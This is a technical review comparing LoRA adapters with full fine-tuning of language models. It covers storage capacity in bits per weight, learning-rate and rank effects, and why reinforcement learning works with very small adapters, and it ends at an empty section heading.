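Biderman and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each method and put adapters on every matrix, yet LoRA still fell well behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. Their datasets were far too large for the adapters by Thinking Machines' own very rough rule, which is that an adapter needs at least as many weights as there are tokens the model is learning to produce. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights, and the longest runs used 20 billion tokens, over 30 times as many.

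The two methods' equal learning rates in pretraining may reflect how Biderman and colleagues scaled the adapters rather than poor tuning, even though the best rate for adapters is usually 10 times higher. They set α to twice the rank, which multiplied BA by 2. At rank 256, Thinking Machines' fixed α of 32 multiplies it by only one eighth. The same change to B therefore moved the model's weights 16 times as far in the Biderman study, so one would expect a lower best rate there. Better tuning might still have narrowed the gap, but it is hard to see how it would remove a gap that kept widening with more data and was smaller at higher ranks.

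The code instruction results fit the parity claim less well. A rank-64 adapter has about 160 million weights, more than double the dataset's 73 million tokens, so by the rule it should have had more than enough capacity. After four epochs it still trailed full fine-tuning by a small margin, equivalent to about nine HumanEval problems. Repeated passes through the data may require more adapter capacity than the single pass that Thinking Machines used. Still, a developer who followed the rule here would have chosen too small an adapter.

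*SRPO* (2026) also cites a later Thinking Machines publication for a 13% shortfall after large-scale supervised training. The company had argued that adapters could match full retraining, but it seems to have found that they fall short when the dataset is large enough.

### Equal loss and equal performance

Two models can have the same log loss without being equally good at a task. Loss averages over every token, including many that hardly matter, while one wrong digit can make an answer wrong. So the matching loss curves from Thinking Machines don't by themselves show that the two methods produce equally capable models.

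*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests how well loss predicts quality, using 224 training runs on two 8-billion-weight models and GPT-5.5 to grade the answers to customers' tasks. For a given model, dataset and training method, runs with lower loss generally produced better answers. The correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that loss ranked the runs perfectly. This supports using loss to choose a learning rate, but it doesn't show whether an adapter and a full update with the same loss are equally good, because each correlation covers only one of the methods. Loss predicted quality poorly across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades.

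The study's average gap in loss between LoRA and full fine-tuning was at most 0.008 nats, much smaller than the effect of a single setting. At the recommended learning rate, LoRA's loss was 0.045 nats higher with a constant rate, which Thinking Machines used, than with one that was gradually lowered.

In *LLiMba* (2026), a project to teach a small language model Sardinian, loss was misleading for one adapter. The adapter used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. It reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning and translated as well or better in most directions, but it made up facts more aggressively than any other fine-tuned version. A comparison based only on loss would have ranked it above full fine-tuning, though this is one adapter in one unusual project.

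LoRA has done well in some direct checks of quality. In *Practical LoRA Research*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2025), working for Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes. They used between 1,000 and 30,000 examples and had another language model apply five pass-or-fail tests to each note. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples. In their experience, even small differences in loss can go with significant differences in quality, so their check is more useful than another set of loss curves.

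### Replications and failures

Independent replications of the supervised results are still small. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, which trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples, confirmed that LoRA matches full fine-tuning and that its best learning rate is about 10 times higher. That rate was not completely independent of rank, since it was lower at lower ranks. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments includes instructions for supervised training, but its curves showing LoRA matching full fine-tuning come from reinforcement learning.

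*AdaMame* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, using a learning rate 10 times higher for LoRA. On mathematics problems in several languages, the LoRA model scored 60.6% and the fully fine-tuned model 59.2%. The comparison used only that one pair of rates, so it shows that the rule of thumb can work without a search, but not which method is better when both are well tuned.

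*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports that a rank-8 adapter did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on two difficult programming tests after nine epochs. It suggests that the adapter may have been too small for the change the data required. Because the experiment used a single low rank, we can't tell whether a larger adapter or a different learning rate would have done better.

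Changing what the model is trained to write can also close a gap. Alderete and colleagues kept their preset learning rates and trained LoRA to add a one-sentence reason after each safety verdict. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, enough to match full fine-tuning. Adding a sentence of the same length with no useful content did not improve accuracy.

### Testing one cause at a time

Fireworks AI, which sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning, investigated why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in particular cases. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on three artificial tasks with automatic checks, and varied the training data, learning rate and rank.

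In one task, the model had to run short programs in an invented language and write out a trace of every intermediate state. With 10,000 training examples and the original settings, full fine-tuning's share of exactly correct traces was 31 percentage points higher than LoRA's. A search over learning rates removed this gap. On the full set of 480 test programs, LoRA then got 475 traces exactly right and full fine-tuning got 474. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 80 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who only multiplied the full fine-tuning rate by 10 could have gotten much worse results from LoRA.

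Another task was to arrange components on a line with as little wiring as possible while obeying strict rules. Training on ten times as many different examples, without extra training steps, halved the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, while quadrupling the rank changed LoRA's score by only one point. In a later comparison, the rank-32 adapter produced valid arrangements 76.33% of the time and full fine-tuning 83.00%. A higher learning rate brought LoRA within 0.33 points of full fine-tuning. With only 300 test examples, the true difference could be as large as about 4 points in one direction or 5 in the other, so the two methods may still differ.

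Rank did matter for register allocation, where a program's values must share a processor's few storage slots without conflicts. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 increased the share of valid answers by eight percentage points and closed most of the gap. Fireworks AI had not yet varied the learning rate or the data for this task, so changing either might also have helped the smaller adapter.

The researchers then trained one model on all three tasks, using the same total number of steps as for a single task. Full fine-tuning led the rank-32 LoRA adapter by 11.25 points on average. A better learning rate raised LoRA's average by 5.61 points, and increasing the rank to 128 added another 1.35. Full fine-tuning was still 4.29 points ahead, with better scores on all three tasks.

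When Fireworks AI tripled the number of steps, so that each task got as much training as it had on its own, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. If the adapters had been running out of capacity, more training should have widened the gap. Full fine-tuning seems instead to have learned faster from a small amount of training on each task. However, its 4.29-point lead with fewer steps comes from a single run of each method, and Fireworks AI had not searched for a new full fine-tuning learning rate on the mixture, so the lead could be larger.

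## How much information can an adapter hold?

Fireworks AI's experiments show that an adapter with too little training can look like one that is too small. To tell them apart, one has to estimate how much information an adapter of a given rank can store and how much a dataset contains. Thinking Machines estimated both in bits, which gives the size of the largest dataset an adapter of each rank can hold. This limit is a useful first check, but it has been wrong in several experiments, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more.

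### The information budget

The storage estimate comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on synthetic facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), using datasets that contained a known amount of information so they could calculate how much each model had stored. The models stored at most about 2 bits per weight, even with the weights compressed to 8 bits each. A model with 7 billion weights could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the information in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

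The estimate of how much information the dataset holds uses log loss. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model, and one wants to send the other a text. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to send, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. If both copies train on each token after it arrives, later tokens tend to take fewer bits. The total for the whole text is the sum of the log losses over one pass, so that sum is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the text. According to Thinking Machines, a dataset usually takes around 1 bit per token.

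At 2 bits per weight and 1 bit per token, an adapter can memorise about twice as many tokens as it has weights. (The rule of one weight per token in the previous section leaves a safety margin of two.)

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4096 by 4096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4096 by 11,008. A rank-1 adapter adds one weight for every row and every column of each matrix. That makes 4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104 = 78,080 weights per layer, or about 2.5 million in total.

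| Update to Llama-2-7B | Weights trained | Bits it can hold, or tokens at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Rank 16 | 40 million | 80 million |
| Rank 64 | 160 million | 320 million |
| Rank 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion |
| Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 14 billion |

The 20 billion tokens that Biderman and colleagues used for continued pretraining are about 16 times what the rank-256 adapter can hold, which is consistent with the wide gap they found there. Their 103 million tokens of mathematics instructions are too many for rank 16 but take up only a third of the capacity of rank 64, which came close to full fine-tuning. The code instructions are again an exception, because their 73 million tokens should just fit into even the rank-16 adapter, yet it fell well short of full fine-tuning.

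### Newer estimates of bits per weight

Adapters may hold less than 2 bits per weight, but most newer measurements are higher. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. But the number depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for small models that memorised random labels.

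Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information adapters can store. Each of their training sequences had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. Because no sequence helps to predict another, a trained model that can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits must have stored part of it. The researchers increased the number of sequences until the total stored nearly stopped rising. The table shows their results for a small model with 2.2 million weights, first trained on Wikipedia text.

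| What they trained | Weights trained | Bits per weight after 16,000 steps | Bits per weight after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
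| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

So 2 bits per weight is a fair, slightly cautious figure for LoRA. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model, reached 2.53 bits per weight after 64,000 steps and was still improving. If a rank-16 adapter on Llama-2-7B stored 3.4 bits per weight, as in the small model, it could hold about 136 million bits. Lack of capacity would then be an even less likely explanation for its poor result on 73 million tokens of code instructions.

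An adapter's capacity depends on which layers it is attached to as well as on how many weights it has. Feed-forward adapters held one and a half times as much information as attention adapters of nearly the same size, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B they held more than four times as much. Thinking Machines had already found an advantage for feed-forward layers with real training data.

How much an adapter can store also depends on the base model, but it doesn't seem to depend on what that model knows. When Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a model with random, untrained weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per weight. The frozen output layer was too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%. After they added a single trainable number that scaled the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than on the model trained on Wikipedia.

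### Why the budget misleads

The budget measures the capacity needed to memorise a dataset, but a model can learn a great deal from text without memorising it. At 2 bits per weight, even all of Llama-2-7B's weights could not hold 20 billion tokens, and at 3.6 bits they could do so only by losing nearly everything stored before. Full fine-tuning still kept improving on those tokens.

Developers nearly always pretrain models on far more text than the weights could hold. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand for every bit it can store. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity, then start to generalise and store less about individual examples. An adapter needs room only for the part of the data that helps with new text. A coding convention that appears in ten thousand files, for example, has to be stored only once. Thinking Machines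 acknowledges that its estimate overstates the capacity this kind of learning requires, and lists a better measure as an open question.

The 2-bit figure also doesn't show how quickly an adapter learns, because it describes what a model can store after very long training. The rank-16 adapter in the table above was trained for about 32,000 passes through its 4,096 sequences, while Biderman and colleagues made at most 16 passes through their instruction data. An adapter could have enough capacity for a whole dataset and still be far from learning it all when training stops, which may be what happened with the code instructions.

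The budget works well in at least one case, the clinical-note experiment with Qwen3-4B, where ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples and rank 8 did not. Each example had about 1,000 output tokens (Baseten, 2025), so the model had roughly 30 million tokens to learn. With adapters on every layer, rank 4 can hold about 17 million bits and rank 8 about 33 million, so the budget correctly predicts that rank 4 would fall behind and rank 8 would not. This may be partly luck, because by the same arithmetic rank 1 should have been full after about 4,000 examples, but it too fell behind only at 30,000.

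### What running out looks like

An adapter that runs out of capacity usually keeps learning. In experiments by Thinking Machines, small adapters kept improving after they fell behind full fine-tuning, but each further gain took more data.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found a similarly smooth pattern when they trained adapters to recite text word for word. They fitted the fall in loss with the formula

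fall in loss = C × r^a × ℓ^(−b) + c

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other letters are constants that depend on the model and the data. A higher rank increases the fall and a longer text reduces it, with no sudden break at any particular size. The fit was close for both models they tested, on ordinary text and on random tokens. They left out runs in which the loss had already dropped below 0.69 nats, so the formula describes adapters that are still struggling.

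Exact recall can fail much more abruptly than the loss suggests. A model that always picks its most likely next token is guaranteed to pick the correct one only if it gives that token a probability above 1/2. One mistake changes the context for everything after it. Xu and colleagues saw adapters with an average loss near zero that got almost no tokens right, because mistakes on a few difficult tokens early in the text caused mistakes in the rest.

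An adapter can fail to reproduce a text even when it has enough capacity. On Qwen3-8B, an adapter of rank 128 reproduced 40% of the tokens in a long text after ordinary training. When the researchers concentrated training on the tokens to which the model still assigned a probability below 1/2, an adapter of the same rank reproduced all of them. Much of the ordinary training had gone to tokens the model already predicted well.

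Training an adapter on too much random data can leave it storing no measurable information. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 93% of the information in 1,600 sequences and 54% of the information in 3,200. With 6,400 sequences, it stored no measurable part of any of them after 16,000 steps. A pretrained model starts out worse than chance at predicting random tokens because it was trained on real language, and the measure counts nothing as stored until the adapter has brought those predictions up to chance.

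### New facts

The most direct way to test an adapter's storage is to teach it new facts, and a very small adapter can hold thousands of them. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for ten epochs, using questions the model could not answer. The adapters learned every fact in a set of 500 and 98% of the facts in a set of 3,000.

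When Pletenev and colleagues mixed in ten facts the model already knew for every new one, the adapter learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts, even though the known facts should need hardly any storage. When they instead added ten paraphrases of each new question, which gave the same number of extra examples, the adapter learned 99%. They conclude that familiar facts slow learning down without limiting what the adapter can eventually learn. All these scores come from the same questions the adapters trained on, so they measure recall, not whether the model can use the facts elsewhere.

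Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on models with 8 billion weights. One dataset was a phone book of invented names and numbers, and the other contained statements that contradict facts the model had already learned, such as "Paris is in Italy". Recall rose with rank and fell as the researchers added items, and it fell sooner at lower ranks. They interpret this as evidence that an adapter's rank limits how much it can hold.

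A rank-32 adapter could not fully learn a phone book of 64,000 tokens, but lack of storage was probably not the reason. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter of that rank has nearly 90 million weights, enough to store about 175 million bits. Even if every token in the phone book were completely unpredictable, the book would contain only about 1.1 million bits, less than 1% of that capacity. The adapter may have had too little training, since it probably saw each entry only about five times in 1,500 steps of eight examples each.

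Splitting the same phone book among eight rank-4 adapters restored high accuracy, as long as the researchers always chose the right adapter for each question. Back and colleagues attribute this to more efficient use of capacity. However, if each small adapter also trained for 1,500 steps, as their settings suggest, it saw its entries eight times as often, which could also explain the improvement. Back and colleagues also found that low-rank adapters stored the most per weight, while Tan and colleagues found the opposite after much longer training. The shorter training could explain the difference, since a large adapter would not have had time to fill up.

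In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained adapters for a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 on questions and answers about whole documents, then asked the model new questions without showing it the documents.

| Documents | Rank | Learning rate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 0.00004 | 71.1% |
| 50 | 64 | 0.00004 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 128 | 0.00004 | 64.0% |
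| 99 | 128 | 0.00004 | 55.2% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00004 | 46.7% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00002 | 61.6% |

Figuerola Hurtado concludes that the rank has to grow with the number of documents. A higher rank clearly helped with 50 documents, but the rank-64 adapter had 103 million weights, so each document would have had to contain about 4 million bits to fill it. In the last two rows, rank 256 seemed worse than rank 128 at first but was better with half the learning rate, so comparing ranks at a fixed learning rate can be misleading.

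Improving the training data raised accuracy more than increasing the adapter's rank did. With 15 documents, doubling the rank added only about 3 points. Shortening the answers and removing trivia then raised accuracy from 57.7% to 85.7%, including questions the model should decline to answer. Every result comes from a single run, and there is no comparison with full fine-tuning.

### New procedures

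In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) describe what may be the budget's clearest failure. They trained models to lead customers through branching procedures, such as booking a trip, using conversations written by another language model. A language model then rated 200 new conversations for each trained model on a scale from 1 to 5.

For travel booking, with a model of 3 billion weights and 1,912 training conversations, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for carrying out the procedure correctly. LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54 at ranks from 16 to 128. For a 55-step insurance procedure, with a model of 8 billion weights, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. The gap was much smaller for technical support, where full fine-tuning scored 4.50 and LoRA scored 4.14.

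Memorising the travel conversations should have been easy. By the researchers' count, the rank-16 adapter had 13 million weights, enough for about 13,600 tokens per conversation, and no path through the procedure took more than 17 turns. The rank-32 adapter learned what such conversations sound like, and even predicted unseen ones better than full fine-tuning did (a loss of 0.81 against 0.89), but it did not learn which step should come next.

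The researchers attribute the failure to rank. When they decomposed the full updates into singular values, the strongest 128 components captured only 43 to 51% of the squared strength. Like the similar analysis by Biderman and colleagues, this doesn't show that the task needs all the components.

Poor tuning could also explain much of the result. Dennis and colleagues tried one learning rate for LoRA and set α to twice the rank, which multiplies BA by 2 at every rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou derived that, with that setting, the best learning rate falls as the rank rises. The travel scores did get worse from rank 32 to rank 128, much as Figuerola Hurtado's did before the learning rate was lowered. Dennis and colleagues argue that another learning rate would not have helped, because LoRA's loss on unseen conversations had reached its minimum by the third epoch. That shows the runs were long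 enough, but a different rate could still have produced a better model.

### New languages

Developers who teach a model a new language with adapters tend to choose high ranks. *Soro* (2026), a project to build a chatbot for Tajik, used rank 128 for continued pretraining of a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights and rank 64 for one with 27 billion. Its developers reasoned that acquiring new linguistic knowledge requires larger changes to a model than adjusting its behaviour. They used LoRA because their computing power was limited, so their choice isn't evidence that LoRA teaches a model a language as well as full fine-tuning does.

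Some of these projects also train weights outside the adapter. *Racka* (2026) adapted Qwen3-4B to Hungarian with a rank-64 adapter and trained 520 million weights in all, but an adapter of that rank on every layer has only about 130 million. Most of the rest are probably in the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers and is especially important for a language the model has rarely seen.

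Experiments with different ranks suggest that new languages need more capacity than familiar ones. In *Which LoRA?* (2026), a study of multilingual instruction tuning, scores in the new language depended strongly on rank, while English scores hardly changed. *Adapting Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) studied Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Raising the rank from 8 to 16 lowered perplexity from 6.53 to 5.93 for GPT-2 medium but only from 3.85 to 3.79 for Mistral-7B.

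For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, perplexity fell from 129.55 at rank 8 to 8.98 at rank 16. The paper attributes this to the smaller adapter lacking the capacity to make up for the model's poor handling of Cyrillic letters. A failed training run would look the same, and seems more likely because rank mattered little for the other models.

High-rank adapters can be good enough to use in practice. *LLiMba* compared full fine-tuning with four adapters at the supervised stage of teaching a model Sardinian, and used one of rank 256 for the final version. That adapter divides α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank, which gives a large adapter's output more weight.

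### New domains and recent events

In specialist domains, LoRA's results range from much worse than full fine-tuning to clearly better. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2025) adapted translation models to subjects such as health and law. At rank 64, LoRA achieved 65% of what full fine-tuning did, with 11% as many trainable weights. Raising the rank further brought smaller and smaller gains.

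*IKnow* (2025) continued pretraining on documents from a new domain, using models that had already been instruction-tuned. With plain next-word training, full fine-tuning cut Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on one set of questions from 34.71 to 0.2, while LoRA raised it to 37.19. A drop that large suggests the fully fine-tuned model could no longer answer in the expected form. The two methods scored about the same on the other set of questions.

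*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for adapters in continued pretraining. The researchers trained models on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after each model's original training data ended, then tested them on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about later news. Llama-3.2-3B began with a score of 0.484. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.540, while LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. Retraining the same model changed its score by 0.015, so neither gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is larger than ordinary variation between runs. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on the smaller Gemma-3-1B once the rank was high enough.

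The rank-256 adapter succeeded even though 6 billion tokens is nearly eight times what its roughly 390 million weights could memorise by the budget. The pages contained little that was new to the model. Between 60 and 70% of the web addresses had already appeared in earlier crawls, and even full fine-tuning improved the score by only 0.056. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run. A dataset almost seven times larger, though of lower quality, improved only one of the three models they tried it on. There was more to learn from the mathematical web pages that Biderman and colleagues used. A fully fine-tuned model was still learning from them after 16 billion tokens, when the best adapter had stopped improving.

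## Why can reinforcement learning work with tiny adapters?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its own text, and the only outside information it gets is the score of each attempt. That is very little information compared with continued pretraining, where the model reads text written by others and almost every token can teach it something. A very small adapter should therefore have room for what the model learns from the scores. On mathematics problems, adapters of rank 1 have done as well as full fine-tuning. Adapters sometimes fail in reinforcement learning, but the worst failures have come from unstable or badly tuned training, and some occurred with the largest adapters.

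### One bit per attempt

Thinking Machines made this argument about policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Each attempt gets a score, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the average score of all the attempts at the same problem gives the attempt's advantage, which is positive if it did better than average. One attempt then changes the weights by

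update = (direction that makes this attempt more likely) × advantage

The training program can calculate the direction from the model and the attempt, without knowing whether the answer was right. So any information in the update about what earns a reward must come from the advantage, which is a single number.

By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a message can increase the information it carries about its source. Someone told only whether a coin landed heads can't learn anything more about the toss by analysing the answer. Likewise, the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. An advantage that can take B different values carries at most log₂B bits, regardless of the model's size or the attempt's length. For a pass-or-fail check, that limit is roughly one bit.

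Each score carries at most one bit of information, and less if it is easy to predict. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, each score carries about 0.47 bits on average. If it never succeeds, the scores carry no information and the model learns nothing.

Supervised training provides far more information than reinforcement learning does. Thinking Machines estimates around 1 bit per token, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits per token for pretraining. On either estimate, a thousand-token worked answer contains at least a thousand times as much information as a pass-or-fail score.

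Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million weights. At two bits per weight, it could hold nearly 20 times as much information as the run supplied.

Thinking Machines applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts, which provide at most about one bit of information each. The company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, but did not test this.

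By this argument, a small adapter can hold the information in the rewards, but it may still be unable to make the change needed to earn higher rewards, especially if the model lacks the skill to begin with.

The updates also contain a lot of noise, such as the particular wording of each attempt, which could fill up an adapter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that this noise may not matter, because accidental features differ between attempts and tend to cancel out, while features that go with success add up. Supervised training has no score to separate the two kinds of feature, so it treats every token in a worked example as equally worth learning.

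### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested its prediction on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. It used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B because the Qwen models' pretraining had included data meant to improve their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for full fine-tuning and for each adapter rank. Even at rank 1, LoRA's best accuracy matched full fine-tuning's to within the noise of reinforcement learning. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates.

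They then trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a dataset of about 103,000 generally harder problems. With the best learning rate for each method, accuracy rose almost identically with full fine-tuning and with adapters of every size. Results were similar on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. Models trained by either method also wrote longer solutions, went back to correct mistakes and checked their own work, so the adapters seem to have learned much the same behaviour. To save time, the researchers limited solutions to 8,192 tokens, which lowered both methods' scores.

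Some evidence comes from other kinds of reward. Li and colleagues describe a study in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when LLaMA-7B learned from human preferences. They also cite Tina, which used LoRA and reinforcement learning to substantially improve a 1.5-billion-weight model's reasoning for about $9.

### Thirteen trained weights

A rank-1 adapter still has millions of weights. Morris and colleagues developed TinyLoRA to find out how many of them reinforcement learning needs. It changes each weight matrix W to

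W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, truncated to its strongest few components (two in the main experiments). Vᵀ measures how strongly the input matches each component's input direction. The part in brackets mixes those measurements, and UΣ turns the mixture into an output. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much each P contributes.

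The weight matrices can also share the same v values. If they all do, the adapter for the whole model consists of just u numbers. With u = 13 and 16 bits per number, it takes up 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained weights, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% with 13 weights and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

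The reinforcement learning run involved about 90,000 attempts. At one bit per attempt, the scores could have carried up to 90,000 bits. That may be a valid upper limit, but the 13 weights can hold only 208 bits, so it was hundreds of times more than the model needed to store.

It is less clear what the model learned. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their figures give this some support. In another set of experiments, they list the same model's GSM8K score before this training as 88.2%, not 76%. A different prompt or method of extracting the answer could explain the discrepancy, in which case much of the 15-point gain may have come from learning the test's format. In those experiments, a model with 13 trained weights scored 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points.

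The supervised comparison also changes both the training signal and the source of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model learned from scores on its own writing, while in supervised training it learned from worked answers written by someone else. Morris and colleagues note that the outcome might differ if the model wrote the worked answers itself.

The other experiments used 8,523 harder problems and six mathematics tests. The table shows the average scores.

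| Model | Untrained | About 200 weights | About 100,000 weights | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Full fine-tuning did best for all three models. For the two instruction-tuned models, training an adapter with about 100,000 weights achieved over 90% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Qwen2.5-7B-Math had more room to improve, and the adapter achieved only 80% of the improvement and scored 4.5 points lower than full fine-tuning.

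Full fine-tuning's lead is uncertain. Nearly two thirds of it comes from two short competition tests, and full fine-tuning solved about three more problems on each. Morris and colleagues also took the full fine-tuning scores from an earlier study, so the training may have differed in other ways. Even if the lead is real, it isn't evidence against ordinary LoRA, because even a rank-1 adapter has many times more than 100,000 weights.

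### Had Qwen already seen the problems?

Morris and colleagues found that tiny adapters worked much better on Qwen models than on Llama models, which generally needed about ten times as many trained weights to perform equally well. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained weights and barely improved with fewer than five. They mention that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems, as another research group had suggested, though differences in the models' design could also contribute.

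If Qwen had already been trained on such problems, reinforcement learning would mostly have needed to bring out solutions the model could already produce. That could explain why 13 weights were enough, but the result would then be a poor guide to tasks that are new to a model. The evidence for rank-1 adapters is stronger, because Thinking Machines also found that they matched full fine-tuning on Llama.

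Larger models needed fewer trained weights than smaller ones to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues infer that training a handful of weights may be enough to teach models with trillions of weights many tasks. This is a long extrapolation, because their experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to about 8 billion weights.

### When larger adapters fail

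In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a case where a larger adapter did worse than a smaller one, so capacity is not all that matters. They trained adapters of different ranks on the base version of Qwen3-8B, using one pass through 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems and eight attempts at each problem.

| Rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 78.1% |
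| 16 | 76.2% |
| 32 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 2.3% |

The adapters of rank 128 and 256 had enough capacity for a good solution, but training didn't find it. A rank-128 adapter can make any change that a rank-64 adapter can, by leaving half of its directions unused. The run also supplied at most about 43,000 bits of information, while even the rank-1 adapter had 2.7 million weights.

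Kazakov and Javat tested whether noisy updates were the cause. When they doubled the batch size from 64 to 128, which should reduce the noise, accuracy at rank 64 fell from 73.1% to 8.7%. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same result. Making 16 attempts at each problem instead of eight raised accuracy at rank 256 only to 6.6%.

Kazakov and Javat call the failure "rank collapse", but the larger adapters may never have started learning. At a batch size of 256, training accuracy stayed near zero at ranks 64 and above, while rank 8 improved slowly. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates in one pass through the data, so the larger adapters could have been learning too slowly. Kazakov and Javat doubt this fully explains the failure, because some other adapters still learned from the same number of updates.

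Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate (0.00001) and the same α (32) at every rank, so the adapter's output was multiplied by 32 at rank 1 but by an eighth at rank 256. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could shift the point at which training fails. Thinking Machines saw no such failure at rank 128 with the same base model, so a high rank is not enough to cause it. A developer who sees a large adapter fail in reinforcement learning should try other settings before concluding that the task needs full fine-tuning.

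Other adapters fail because their updates are too large. In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied PiSSA and MiLoRA, two variants of LoRA that start from components of the base weights instead of setting B to zero. Both improve on LoRA in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning their rewards collapsed because the model's behaviour changed too quickly. This is a particular problem for policy-gradient methods, which train the model on attempts made by a slightly earlier version of it. If the model changes too much between updates, those attempts no longer reliably indicate how to improve it.

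### Full fine-tuning, DoRA and QuanTA

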